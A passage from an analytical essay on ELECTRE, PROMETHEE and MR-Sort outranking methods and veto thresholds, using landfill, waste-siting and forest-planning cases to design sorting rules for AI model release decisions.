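The planners accept a statement if its credibility is at least the cutting level. At a cutting level of 0.7, A stops outranking B once its groundwater score falls below about 34.4, a shortfall of 35.6 points. If A's concordance were only 0.70, just enough to pass, a shortfall of more than 32.5 would defeat the statement. With these weights, then, groundwater can defeat an otherwise successful statement at a shortfall between 32.5 and 35.6, depending on how the options compare on the other criteria, so the stated veto threshold of 40 never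 affects the result. Anyone auditing a release rule of this kind would need to calculate the shortfall that defeats a statement rather than rely on the stated threshold.

In a worked case by Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, an option also fails before it reaches the stated veto threshold. The case has three equally weighted criteria, a veto threshold of 4 points and a cutting level of 0.6. An option with full support on two criteria that falls 3 points short on the third has a credibility of 0.67 and passes. At 3.5 points short, its credibility drops to 0.5 and it fails.

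Planners who want the veto to take effect closer to its stated threshold could use ELECTRE IS, a later method for choosing a single option. It grades concordance with q and p as ELECTRE III does, but keeps an all-or-nothing veto. The shortfall needed to trigger the veto falls by up to q points as the majority for the statement shrinks, so in the landfill example the veto would take effect at a shortfall between 35 and 40. A's majority of 0.80 is as large as it can be with groundwater counting against it, so A would still outrank B with a groundwater score of 33. ELECTRE III, with the same thresholds and cutting level, rejects the statement that A outranks B.

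In ELECTRE III, a majority of criteria can outweigh a poor score on another criterion, as long as the gap on that criterion stays below the veto threshold. With a groundwater score of 40, for example, A is 30 points behind on the criterion that matters most for drinking water, but the other three criteria outweigh it without any loss of credibility. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025), which uses ELECTRE III, therefore overstates what the method does when it describes it as a model in which strong performance on one criterion cannot compensate for poor performance on another. da Silva Vieira and colleagues more carefully call versions with a veto non-compensatory only for the criteria where the veto applies.

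In both versions, as Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot note, raising an option's score on any criterion never makes it stop outranking another option, and an option at least as good as another on every criterion always outranks it. A developer therefore could not make a release option lose to its rival in this pairwise test by improving its safeguards, provided that the other scores stayed the same.

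### What a veto defeats

Comparing options a and b involves testing two statements, "a is at least as good as b" and "b is at least as good as a". *ELECTRE-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2019) defines the four possible outcomes. If only the first statement passes, a is preferred. If only the second passes, b is preferred. If both pass, the options are indifferent, and if neither passes, they are incomparable.

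With a cutting level of 0.7 and a groundwater score of 40 for A, A is preferred, because the statement that A is at least as good as B has a credibility of 0.80 and the reverse statement has a credibility of 0.525. If A's score is 33, the first credibility falls to 0.48 and the second is still 0.525. Both are below the cutting level, so the sites are incomparable. Because of the veto, the statement that A is at least as good as B no longer holds, but this doesn't establish that B is at least as good as A or rule A out.

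Lowering A's groundwater score further would not bring B closer to winning. Even if that score were zero, B's credibility would be 0.525, because A would still be much cheaper and somewhat easier to reach. The weighted sum, by contrast, ranks A first until A's groundwater score falls below 17.5, and ranks B first after that. Between 17.5 and about 34.4, the weighted sum recommends A but the outranking rule does not. Below 17.5, the weighted sum recommends B, which has safer water, while the outranking rule, supposedly the stricter of the two, still recommends neither site.

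To win at this cutting level, B needs more support of its own. If its cost score rose from 60 to 70, its shortfall on cost would shrink to 10 points, and half of that criterion's weight would count in its favor. B's credibility would then be exactly 0.70. With A's groundwater score at 33, B would outrank A and A would not outrank B. With A's groundwater score at 40, each site would outrank the other, so the method would treat them as indifferent.

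A veto can also decide a choice by itself if the other option already has enough support. In a 2010 survey of the ELECTRE methods, Figueira and colleagues compare an option that scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4 out of 10 with one that scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. All four criteria have equal weight, and q, p and v are 1, 2 and 3 points. The first option has the higher weighted sum, 8.125 to 8.100, but its 3.1-point shortfall on the last criterion triggers a veto, so it cannot outrank the second. The second option trails by no more than 1.2 points on any criterion and has a concordance of 0.90, so it outranks the first and is preferred. (The survey prints 0.80, but the four terms it adds come to 0.90.) Without the veto and at a cutting level of 0.7, each option would have outranked the other, and the two would have been indifferent.

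B trails A by 20 points on the criterion with the most weight. Vetted access had the same problem in the earlier release example, so no veto on misuse, however strict, could have made the method recommend it.

The cutting level matters as much as the veto does. The same pairs of credibilities produce different verdicts as it moves:

| Cutting level | A's groundwater score is 40 | A's groundwater score is 33 |
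|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Indifferent | B preferred |
| 0.6 or 0.7 | A preferred | Incomparable |
| 0.9 | Incomparable | Incomparable |

A low cutting level lets B win with only 0.525 of the weight, while a high one makes almost every difficult pair incomparable. Someone who wanted a particular answer could try to get it by adjusting the cutting level without changing any scores, so the level needs as much justification as the thresholds.

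ELECTRE I was designed to produce a shortlist, and an option can stay on it despite a veto. No option on the shortlist, known as the kernel, outranks another, and each option left out is outranked by at least one option on it. If A's groundwater score is 30, ELECTRE I treats A and B as incomparable, meaning that neither outranks the other, so the shortlist contains both. A would even outrank a third site with equally poor groundwater protection and lower scores on everything else.

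In a release decision, a veto threshold on biological misuse could stop a developer from claiming that general release is at least as good as vetted access, but it could not by itself prohibit general release. Prohibiting it would require either a minimum score that every option must reach or a comparison with a fixed reference profile instead of a rival option. Without one of these, the developer's rule must at least state what happens when two options are incomparable, for instance that the more restrictive one applies.

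### From credibilities to a ranking

With two options, a fixed cutting level is enough. With ten there are 90 statements to test, and the results may run in circles or leave many pairs incomparable. ELECTRE III therefore doesn't use one fixed cutting level to produce its ranking. It uses a procedure called distillation, which draws off the best options in layers. Tervonen, Figueira and colleagues (2008), in *SMAA-III*, set out the steps:

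1. Find the highest credibility among the options still to be ranked.
2. Subtract a margin from it, usually 0.30 minus 0.15 times that credibility. The highest credibility below the result becomes a temporary cutting level.
3. Count a as outranking b if its credibility is above the temporary level and also exceeds the credibility of b over a by more than the margin, recalculated for a's own credibility.
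4. Give each option a qualification score, which is the number of options it outranks minus the number that outrank it.
5. Put the options with the highest score in the top layer. If several tie, repeat the process among them with a lower temporary level. Then start again with the options that remain.

This is the descending distillation. The ascending distillation works the same way but removes the options with the lowest scores first, building the ranking from the bottom. The final ranking combines the two orders, placing option a above option b if a is ahead in one and ahead or level in the other. If a is ahead in one order and b is ahead in the other, they are incomparable.

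With A's groundwater at 40, the highest credibility is 0.80. Subtracting the margin of 0.18 leaves 0.62. The highest credibility below 0.62 is B's 0.525, which becomes the temporary level. A's 0.80 is above that level and exceeds B's 0.525 by more than the margin, so A ranks first.

At 33, the highest credibility is B's 0.525 and the margin is about 0.22, which leaves 0.30. Neither credibility is below that, so the distillation stops without separating the sites, and they tie in both orders. At a fixed cutting level of 0.7 they were incomparable, which signals a serious conflict. Planners who see them ranked as equals may think they can pick either site and lose nothing.

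If A's groundwater falls to 31, A's credibility is only 0.16. That is low enough to serve as the temporary level, and B's credibility of 0.525 exceeds it by more than the margin. B now ranks first, although its credibility has not changed and would still fail a fixed test at 0.7.

| A's groundwater score | Credibility of A over B | Fixed cutting level of 0.7 | ELECTRE III ranking | Weighted sum |
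|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | A preferred | A first | A first |
| 33 | 0.48 | Incomparable | Tie | A first |
| 31 | 0.16 | Incomparable | B first | A first |

Distillation responds to the difference between the two credibilities as well as their size, so an option that fails to outrank another can end up ranked below it. Planners who want the site with safer groundwater to win may welcome this, but the recommendation comes from the ranking step and its conventional margin, and B never reached the majority that the fixed test requires. Each credibility depends only on the two options being compared, but qualification scores count wins and losses against the whole list, so adding or removing an option can change the order of two others.

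Practitioners often remove the incomparabilities that remain. Tervonen and colleagues report that users found them inconvenient in a final result and soon replaced the partial ranking with a complete one, the median pre-order, which settles incomparable pairs by comparing their positions in the two distillations. Tervonen and colleagues argue that this loses only the incomparability, but in a release decision the incomparability may be the most important thing for a board to see. Figueira and colleagues concede in their 2005 survey that the way a complete ranking treats these pairs is open to criticism.

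Distillation is also hard for outsiders to check. Redondo Pena, Prieto Rebollo and colleagues (2007), in *Use and Evaluation of ELECTRE III/IV*, tested the software that university teams in Paris and Poznań had written for the method. To understand the algorithm, they had to piece it together from several sources. The software let them change the two numbers that set the margin, but they advised other users to keep the defaults. A developer that adopted ELECTRE III should publish the table of credibilities alongside the ranking, since readers can verify the credibilities with a pocket calculator.

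### Net flows in PROMETHEE II

PROMETHEE II ranks options in fewer steps. For each criterion, planners choose one of six standard preference functions, which convert one option's lead over another into a value between 0 and 1. One of the six uses the same q and p as the landfill example. It gives 0 for a lead of up to 5 points and 1 for a lead of 15 or more, and the value rises linearly in between.

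A leads by 20 points on cost, 10 on transport and 5 on noise, so the weighted preference for A over B is 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.475. B leads by 30 points on groundwater, so the weighted preference for B over A is 0.20.

An option's net flow is its average preference over the other options minus their average preference over it. With only two sites, A's net flow is 0.475 − 0.20 = 0.275 and B's is −0.275, so A ranks first. Brans and colleagues summed the preferences in their original paper instead of averaging them, which changes the size of the flows but not the ranking.

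The preference for A over B is 1 minus the ELECTRE III concordance of B over A, and vice versa. With these thresholds, PROMETHEE II uses the same information as the concordance test alone. Once B leads by 15 points on groundwater, a bigger lead makes no difference. A's net flow is 0.275 whether its groundwater score is 40, 33 or zero. The weighted sum, by contrast, would switch to B if that score fell below 17.5.

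PROMETHEE II does have the advantage that its results change gradually as its inputs change. Brans and colleagues took 21 decision problems and repeatedly altered the thresholds at random within a range of 20%. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original ones under PROMETHEE, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 under ELECTRE III. They attributed part of the difference to how distillation counts whole wins and losses. They were testing their own method against its main rival, but their explanation fits the landfill example, in which a two-point change in groundwater protection moved site B from a tie to first place.

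The same paper ranks six imaginary hydroelectric projects on six equally weighted criteria, including construction cost, power output and the number of villages to evacuate. The winning project's total preference over the other five is 2.274, and their total preference over it is 0.808. Its net flow is the difference, 1.466. Averaging the preferences over the five comparisons, instead of adding them, would divide each figure by five.

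A net flow can hide a conflict between the two totals it combines, as two of the losing projects show. Project 2 has more preference in its favour than project 1 (1.980 to 1.099), but also slightly more against it (1.895 to 1.827). PROMETHEE I therefore treats the two as incomparable. PROMETHEE II subtracts the preference against each project from the preference in its favour and ranks project 2 ahead, with a net flow of 0.085 to project 1's −0.728.

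Project 1 would empty eight villages and project 2 only one. The planners in the example chose the simplest preference function for evacuation, under which any difference counts fully. Project 1 therefore loses a sixth of the total weight to project 2 on this criterion, the same as if it emptied only three villages. A more gradual function would distinguish between three villages and eight.

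## What happened when these methods were used in siting and environmental decisions

Public authorities have used outranking methods for decades to choose waste systems and industrial sites. Figueira and colleagues describe ELECTRE as widely used in fields from water management to personnel recruitment. This suggests that analysts find the methods workable, but anyone designing a release rule from one also needs to know whether decision-makers followed the results and what difference a veto made.

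### Two Finnish waste systems

In 1991 and 1992, the municipalities of Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, were looking for a new way to manage household waste. A supervisory group chose the criteria, each municipality's environmental and technical managers set the weights, and analysts compared the options with ELECTRE II. Hokkanen, Rossi and colleagues (1995) report in *The choice of a solid waste management system* that the method led them to recommend central incineration. The municipalities instead chose the second-ranked option, which combined landfilling with burning fuel made from waste.

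The municipalities didn't choose the top-ranked option, even though their own managers had supplied the weights. Two of the analysts later defended this kind of freedom in *Using Multicriteria Methods in Environmental Planning and Management*, a paper by Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen. Lahdelma and colleagues observe that public decision-makers often dislike having a method decide for them. They ask for a full ranking even when they need only one option, so that they can choose the second or third if they have a reason to. The paper argues that decision-makers should be able to do this because they are responsible for the consequences.

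That is a sensible way to use advice, but it would weaken a release rule, because a board that can take the second-ranked option whenever it likes is not bound by the ranking. A ranking also doesn't measure how much worse the second option is than the first, so the municipalities may have given up very little or a great deal.

The Oulu region, further north, used ELECTRE III in a similar process in 1993. Hokkanen and Salminen (1997), in *Choosing a solid-waste management-system using multicriteria decision-analysis*, recommended a combination of landfilling, composting and burning fuel made from waste. They also advised the region to use up all its suitable landfill capacity. The decision-makers commented favourably on the method and were happy with the recommended options.

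In this case the authorities planned to follow the analysts' advice from the beginning of 1995. But the study's summary, published in 1997, still describes that start as a future event. So the decision-makers were expressing satisfaction with a plan, before anyone could know what the system would cost to run or how much it would pollute.

### A waste treatment plant near Savonlinna

Finnish law required an environmental impact assessment for any waste plant handling more than 20,000 tonnes a year. In 1994 and 1995, 28 decision-makers in the Savonlinna area of eastern Finland had to choose a location for such a plant. In *Locating a waste treatment facility by multicriteria analysis* (1997), Hokkanen and Salminen describe using PROMETHEE to compare the possible locations on 14 criteria. They concluded that the method suited a problem with so many criteria and decision-makers.

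Lahdelma and colleagues list 14 criteria. Three concerned building, operating and transport costs, two concerned technical matters, and four covered groundwater, surface water, ecology and landscape. The other five were recreation, housing standards, cultural history, health and noise.

Including every criterion the stakeholders wanted caused problems. Lahdelma and colleagues concede that the criteria for recreation and housing standards overlap slightly, so a site that spoils its surroundings may lose support twice for the same harm. Experts scored some criteria, such as cultural history, on a scale with a few steps, and the analysts assumed that the differences between steps were meaningful. PROMETHEE relies on that assumption whenever it compares a difference with a threshold.

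Long lists of criteria are common in this field. Karagiannidis and Moussiopoulos (1997) used 24 criteria to rank five waste systems for greater Athens with ELECTRE III, although Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE best suited to between about six and thirteen. A long list also reduces the weight of the most serious concern. If all 14 criteria at Savonlinna had carried equal weight, groundwater would have had 7% of the total. In PROMETHEE, a site that ruined the groundwater could then have lost no more than 7% for that damage in any comparison. A developer that added criteria for revenue, user benefit and reputation would reduce the influence of misuse protection in the same way, unless it fixed that criterion's weight beforehand or added a veto.

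### The Turin incinerator

The Province of Turin had to replace Basse di Stura, the biggest landfill in Europe according to Tipaldo's *La costruzione del consenso intorno a un inceneritore di rifiuti* (2006). The province's 1998 plan included incinerators, which few towns were likely to welcome, so in 2000 it opened a public process called *Non rifiutarti di scegliere* ("don't refuse to choose", a pun on the Italian word for waste). Luigi Bobbio of the University of Turin had proposed the process as an experiment in settling such disputes by discussion.

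The province's environment councillor chaired the 45-member commission, which also included 23 mayors, 17 representatives of local associations and committees, and four people from waste companies and consortia, according to *Geopolitiche dei rifiuti* (Dansero, Puttilli and Tecco, 2015). *ELECTRE III as a support for waste incineration participatory decision making* (Norese, 2006) describes how the members worked with a team of facilitators for sixteen months to agree on criteria. Analysts then built one model for the incinerator and another for a landfill to take its ash, and ranked the sites with an ELECTRE method. The ranking was meant only to pick the best sites for a full environmental impact assessment.

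The commission also excluded some sites outright. Local communities pointed out violations of its siting criteria, and Tipaldo reports that the number of possible incinerator sites fell from 17 to 13 and the number of landfill sites from 21 to 9. In December 2001, the commission chose two incinerator sites north of the city, at Volpiano and Chivasso. In *Come smaltire i rifiuti*, Bobbio (2002) reported that the process had ended in an agreed choice and considered it more successful than expected, but warned that a more delicate phase would follow.

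The incinerator went to neither site:

1. In May 2002, the company that owned the Chivasso site refused to negotiate. The municipality of Chivasso held 55% of that company. Volpiano, now the only candidate, backed away as well, although the owner of its site was willing to sell.
2. In November 2002, the mayor of Turin asked for three months to find a site inside the city.
3. In 2003, the city offered two sites, Strada del Francese and Gerbido. Both had come about halfway down the commission's ranking.
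4. In March 2004, the province redrew its three waste planning areas as two, which put Gerbido near the middle of the new southern area.
5. In July 2004, a new study put Gerbido ahead of the one remaining alternative. The province, the waste consortia and the leading municipalities signed an agreement to build there on 23 September, according to the Consiglio regionale del Piemonte, the regional council.

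The plant is now in operation. Politecnico di Torino (2026) describes it as running three lines, with a fourth to come.

Dansero and colleagues attribute the reversal to the municipalities' interests. Turin thought it might have to pay too much compensation to whichever town took the incinerator, and it was becoming the main owner of the company that would run the plant. Tipaldo adds that many of the candidate sites turned out to be occupied or not for sale, and that participants could withdraw without penalty when the result went against them. Tipaldo considers the main weakness of a participatory process that ends in a ranking to be that participants may not respect the ranking.

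Gerbido's rise is harder to judge. Tipaldo attributes it partly to the planned relocation of a heavily polluting factory, which would have been a real improvement to the area, and partly to the new boundaries. The new boundaries changed the site's location score even though the site hadn't moved. An AI developer could similarly change a model's score by redefining which users count as vetted. Still, this history doesn't show whether Volpiano would have been the better site, and the province used the commission's work as originally intended, to find candidates for further study.

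From 2005, the province looked for a second incinerator site. It held closed meetings with individual municipalities instead of using the open commission, but kept much of the old list of criteria. A comparative study in 2007 favoured Settimo Torinese, where residents and the environmental association Legambiente disputed the need for a second plant. The Politecnico then compared four scenarios, with recycling at 52.1% or 65.7% and with or without pre-treatment of the remaining waste. It drew no final conclusion because its clients had asked it not to.

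Legambiente compared the two recycling rates and concluded that the plant was unnecessary. The province compared only the scenarios with and without pre-treatment, and left the recycling rate out of its assessment. By 2015 it still hadn't decided on a site. A recession had meanwhile reduced the amount of waste and the government had ended a subsidy for incinerators, so the delay doesn't prove that the open commission had worked better. But the case does show how an analysis without a recommendation leaves each side free to supply its own. An outranking method that finds two release options incomparable would also leave the sides without a recommendation.

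### A forest plan recalculated with vetoes

Nobody appears to have counted how often a veto has changed a real siting or planning decision. The clearest evidence of what a veto can do comes from *Outranking methods as tools in strategic natural resources planning* (Kangas, Kangas and Pykäläinen, 2001), which recalculated a real plan for state forests in Kainuu, in eastern Finland, with a different method.

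The state agency that managed the forests had compared six strategies on 17 criteria, using a compensatory utility model. The agency, regional and local working groups and the public all weighted the main goals, but the agency decided how much each party's view counted and gave itself half the total weight. Experts weighted the detailed criteria. A strategy that emphasised business came first and one that emphasised nature conservation came last.

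Kangas and colleagues kept the same weights, and PROMETHEE II also ranked the business strategy first with either of two sets of thresholds. They then ran ELECTRE III three times, changing the veto threshold each time. The first threshold was too high to have any effect. The second was 100% of the range between the best and worst strategies on each criterion, and the third was 75% of that range.

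| Strategy | Utility model | ELECTRE III, no effective veto | Veto at 100% of range | Veto at 75% of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Basic (existing policy) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Forest recreation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mixed 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Nature conservation | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The business strategy fell from second place to last between the first and second tests. Kangas and colleagues changed the indifference and preference thresholds as well as the veto between those tests, so the veto may not explain the whole fall. They changed only the veto between the second and third tests, and the basic strategy dropped from first to fifth while forest recreation moved up to first.

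A moderate change in the veto threshold had a large effect partly because discordance rises steeply. The preference threshold was half the range in both tests, so a strategy that trailed another by three-quarters of the range on some criterion had a discordance of 0.5 in the second test and 1, a full veto, in the third.

The ranking procedure added to the effect. Instead of using distillation, Kangas and colleagues scored each strategy by its lowest credibility against any rival. A full veto in one comparison reduced that score to zero, whatever the criterion's weight. The area of fertilised forest had 0.3% of the weight and the agency's financial surplus had 18.6%, but both had the same relative veto threshold, so either could reduce a strategy's score to zero. A developer that put a veto on every criterion would likewise let its least important criterion rule out an option as easily as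 its most important one.

Kangas and colleagues also tried vetoes on only some of the criteria. With vetoes on the conservation criteria, the mixed and nature conservation strategies came out best. With vetoes on the recreation criteria, the basic and forest recreation strategies came out best. Vetoes on the economic criteria other than the change in timber volume did not change the original ranking. Whoever decides which criteria can block an option can therefore strongly influence which option wins. Kangas and colleagues note that analysts usually set the thresholds while decision-makers only choose the weights, and they worry that the veto may give analysts too much influence.

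They present these results as illustrations, since the utility weights did not mean quite the same thing in ELECTRE. This problem does not affect the comparison between the second and third tests, because both used the same weights.

While the agency was planning, a national programme for old forests raised the area it had to conserve from 28,000 to 62,000 hectares, and some of the original strategies no longer complied. To meet the new requirement, planners adapted the basic strategy into Mixed 1 and the business strategy into Mixed 2. Mixed 2 ranked higher than Mixed 1 in the utility model, in PROMETHEE and in ELECTRE III without an effective veto. An effective veto reversed this order in both tests that included one.

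### Sites for American nuclear waste

The United States used a compensatory method for a decision with much higher stakes. The Department of Energy (DOE) had nominated five sites for the country's first permanent repository for highly radioactive waste. In 1986 it had to choose three for "characterization", which meant sinking shafts and testing the rock underground. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the possible cost of this work at $1 billion per site.

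Their analysis broke the decision into objectives, scored every site on each one, and combined the scores into an overall utility. A later critique, *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, found that construction cost had the most influence on the result for the period before the repository closes. This can happen even when cost is given a reasonable weight, if the sites differ much more in cost than in anything else.

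DOE chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Hanford in Washington State. Hanford had ranked last of the five sites in the analysis, so the department passed over two sites with higher scores. One reason it gave was the diversity of rock types. Three of the five sites were in salt, Yucca Mountain was in volcanic tuff and Hanford was in basalt, so the list needed Hanford to cover three kinds of rock.

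In its report on the analysis, DOE had already warned that the three best sites would not necessarily make the best set of three, because diversity is a property of the set. It also said that the Secretary of Energy would decide and that nobody should use the method by itself to pick the sites. The argument for diversity has merit, since a flaw in one kind of rock could rule out every site in that rock. But DOE applied it after the scoring, so outsiders could not see how much utility the department was willing to give up for diversity.

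Outranking would also have missed combinations of options, because it compares single options unless analysts list the combinations. A developer using ELECTRE would have to enter a mixed package, such as OpenAI's staged release of Astra, as a separate option.

Political decisions soon overrode the analysis. On 28 May 1986, DOE announced the three sites and indefinitely postponed work on sites for a second repository. ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) warned in its headline that dropping the second-repository sites endangered the whole programme. In 1987, Congress amended the law to single out Yucca Mountain, where the repository has never opened. A lobbyist told The Texas Observer (1988) that Congress "did it because it was easy", while a DOE official said that any of the three sites would probably have met the licensing standards.

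### Limits of the published record

Both the recommendation and the decision are known in three outranking cases. The authorities planned to adopt the top recommendation in Oulu, took the second choice in Uusimaa, and chose a site from the middle of the list in Turin. Three cases are too few to estimate how often authorities follow the top recommendation, and the American example suggests that governments override compensatory methods just as readily.

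The methods' contribution is also hard to identify when a process went well. Lahdelma and colleagues report that their environmental assessments took about a year each, except one that took two, but that applying the formal method typically took only a few weeks. Most of the remaining time went on meetings, measurements and the search for criteria and options. They believe the process taught participants to recognise conflicts that rested on misunderstandings, and moved the discussion from rival options to the effects people would accept. That is plausible, but well-run meetings might have done the same without ELECTRE.

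None of these places had a comparison group, and one would be hard to find, since a region chooses a waste system once. Analysts can run a second method on the same data, as Kangas and colleagues did. Roy and Bouyssou did this in 1986, applying ELECTRE III to possible nuclear power plant sites in the north-western United States that other analysts had already compared using utility theory. Running both methods shows where they disagree but can't establish which gives the better decision, and Lahdelma and colleagues accept that there is usually no objective way to find out.

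Most of the accounts come from people with a stake in the method. Hokkanen and Salminen wrote up their own work in Uusimaa, Oulu and Savonlinna, and Bobbio both designed and assessed a process. Such authors know the cases best, but they tend to publish soon after the recommendation, when the participants are still pleased with it. Readers did not learn what had become of the agreed sites at Turin until Tipaldo wrote about them in 2006 and Dansero and colleagues in 2015. None of these accounts measures whether the chosen option did less harm than the rejected ones would have.

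The Finnish analysts later switched to SMAA, a family of methods that can work without agreed weights by calculating which weights would make each option win. Lahdelma and colleagues list ten of their applications between 1991 and 1999. The first four used ELECTRE or PROMETHEE, and the other six used versions of SMAA. They write that weights are hard to obtain from public bodies, partly because some decision-makers lack the time to study the problem and others fear losing votes if they state their preferences openly. An AI company's directors might be just as reluctant to put a number on the importance of revenue relative to biosecurity, particularly if a court could later read it.

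In all these cases the formal method was advisory, so they provide no evidence of how decision-makers behave when a veto binds them. The limits that did bind, Turin's exclusion criteria and Finland's conservation programme, applied to each option without comparing it with another.

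## Sorting a release into classes with vetoes

A release decision needs fixed standards, like those decision-makers in Turin and Finland had to follow, more than it needs a ranking. The survey *Multiple criteria sorting models and methods* points out that a ranking doesn't show whether the top options are good, excellent or poor. If a company ranks four ways to release a model, one will come first even if all four are dangerous.

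Sorting methods put each option into one of several ordered classes that decision-makers define beforehand. A fixed set of scores, called a reference profile, marks the lower limit of each class, and the method compares options with these profiles instead of with one another. Figueira and colleagues call the results absolute judgements, because one option's class doesn't affect any other's.

In a release rule, the company would sort the model together with its safeguards into one of several release options. For example, the classes could be general release, restricted release to vetted users, and no external release. These correspond closely to "accept as is", "accept if ..." and "reject", the classes that Dias and Clímaco (2000) use to illustrate sorting in *ELECTRE TRI for Groups with Imprecise Information on Parameter Values*. The assigned class is best read as the widest release that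 the rule permits, and the company could still hold a model back for other reasons.

Sorting also gives a veto a definite effect. In the landfill example, a veto on groundwater left two sites incomparable, so the planners had no recommendation. In sorting, when a veto stops an option from outranking a fixed limit, the option drops to the class below.

Sorting also takes fewer comparisons than ranking. Sorting ten options into three classes takes at most 20 tests, because each option is compared only with the two limits between classes, whereas ranking them takes 90. The results also cannot contain cycles, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. But decision-makers must answer a harder question, because they have to decide how safe a model must be rather than only which of two models is safer. Engineers face the same question when they zone dangerous land. *Use of multi-criteria-aids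 for risk zoning and management of large area* proposes using ELECTRE TRI to sort ground above the abandoned iron mines of Lorraine, in France, into risk classes.

### Pessimistic and optimistic assignment in ELECTRE TRI

ELECTRE TRI calculates credibility as ELECTRE III does, but it compares each option with class limits instead of rival options. It then applies a fixed cutting level, and either of two procedures can use the results to assign the option to a class.

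- **Pessimistic:** start with the limit of the highest class and work down. Stop at the first limit that the option outranks, and assign the option to the class just above it. If it outranks none of them, it goes into the lowest class.
- **Optimistic:** start with the lowest limit and work up. Stop at the first limit that is preferred to the option, meaning that the limit outranks the option and the option does not outrank the limit. Assign the option to the class just below. If no limit is preferred to it, it goes into the highest class.

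The pessimistic procedure assigns a model to a class only if the evidence shows that the model deserves it, whereas the optimistic procedure does so unless the evidence shows that the model does not. Dias and Clímaco note that the pessimistic class is never higher than the optimistic class.

Figueira and colleagues describe the pessimistic procedure as a relaxed form of the conjunctive rule, under which an option must meet a class's limit on every criterion. ELECTRE TRI instead requires the option to meet the limit on a sufficient majority of criteria and to trigger no veto. Bouyssou and colleagues therefore call this version "pseudo-conjunctive".

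With five criteria and three classes, the full method requires 31 numbers, according to a formula in Ersek Uyanık's *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2023). These are five weights, ten limits, fifteen thresholds and a cutting level. If each criterion's thresholds differ between its two limits, the total rises to 46.

### MR-Sort with vetoes

Majority-rule sorting, or MR-Sort, replaces the slopes in ELECTRE TRI with the all-or-nothing concordance test of ELECTRE I. A model passes if the criteria on which it reaches the limit carry at least a stated share of the total weight, called the majority level.

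Strictly speaking, MR-Sort has no vetoes, and Ersek Uyanık uses the name ELECTRE I-TRI for the version that does. ELECTRE I-TRI adds a second test, which a model passes only if none of its scores falls below the limit by more than the veto margin. The assignment is otherwise pessimistic, starting from the highest class and working down. Ersek Uyanık considers these conditions easier to interpret than those of the full method, which matters if a board will check a decision by hand.

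### A worked release decision

In this invented example, a developer scores a new model from 0 to 100 on four safety criteria and on benefit to users. The safety scores describe the model with its planned safeguards in place. The limit on every criterion is 70 for general release and 45 for restricted release, and the majority level is 0.7. A safety score more than 20 points below the limit for a class vetoes that class, so a score below 50 vetoes general release and a score below 25 vetoes restricted release, while the benefit score cannot veto either class.

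| Criterion | Weight | Score | General release (limit 70) | Restricted release (limit 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology safeguards | 0.25 | 80 | Supports | Supports |
| Cyber safeguards | 0.25 | 48 | Vetoes | Supports |
| Alignment evidence | 0.20 | 75 | Supports | Supports |
| Weight security | 0.15 | 78 | Supports | Supports |
| Benefit | 0.15 | 90 | Supports | Supports |
| **Supporting weight** | | | **0.75** | **1.00** |
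| **Result** | | | **Fails** | **Passes** |

"Weight security" here means protection of the model's own weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft.

The model's support for general release is 0.75, above the required 0.7, but its cyber score is 22 points below the limit, which triggers the veto. It meets every limit for restricted release, so the developer may give it to vetted users. Its weighted sum is 72.2, which would qualify it for general release if the developer applied the same limits of 70 and 45 to the total. An if-then rule that requires at least 70 on every safety criterion for general release would exclude the model, as the veto rule does.

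The three rules come apart when only the cyber score changes:

| Cyber score | Weighted sum | Class by weighted sum | Class by veto rule | If-then rule on general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.2 | Restricted release | No external release | Refuses |
| 48 | 72.2 | General release | Restricted release | Refuses |
| 60 | 75.2 | General release | General release | Refuses |
| 70 | 77.7 | General release | General release | Allows |

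A cyber score of 60 still doesn't support general release but no longer blocks it, so the other four criteria determine the outcome. A score of 20 is below both veto thresholds, but the weighted sum still allows restricted release, and would even with a cyber score of zero.

Full ELECTRE TRI gives the same class in all four rows if the developer sets the indifference, preference and veto thresholds at 5, 10 and 20 points. But, as in the landfill example, the published numbers would be a less reliable guide to the outcome than under MR-Sort, which applies the limits of 70 and 50 exactly. Under ELECTRE TRI, a score of 65 would count as fully meeting the limit of 70, and, with the other scores unchanged, the cyber criterion would block general release at any score below about 52.3 instead of 50.

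### Reducing the veto margin to zero

The if-then rule is a special case of the veto rule. If the developer reduces the veto margin from 20 points to zero on all four safety criteria, any safety score below 70 blocks general release. When no safety score is below 70, all four safety criteria support general release, and their combined weight of 0.85 exceeds the majority level of 0.7, so the model passes whatever its benefit score. General release is therefore allowed exactly when every safety score is at least 70, which is the if-then rule.

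The same argument works at the lower limit, where a zero margin requires 45 on every safety criterion for restricted release.

The equivalence depends on the weights. If benefit had a weight of 0.35, the safety criteria would have a combined weight of only 0.65. A model with perfect safety scores and a benefit score of 60 would then fail the majority test for general release, although the if-then rule would allow it. Raising the majority level to 1 can't replace a zero margin, because it produces what Bouyssou and colleagues call a unanimous model, in which an option must meet the limit on every criterion, including benefit.

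With a margin of 20, the veto rule is equivalent to several if-then rules, any one of which is enough. Bouyssou and colleagues work through an example with three criteria in which a more elaborate sorting rule reduces to a list of twelve minimum profiles. An option passes if it matches or beats at least one of the twelve on every criterion. The rule for general release in the worked decision reduces to only four:

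| Minimum profile | Biology | Cyber | Alignment | Weight security | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| **If-then rule** | **70** | **70** | **70** | **70** | **0** |

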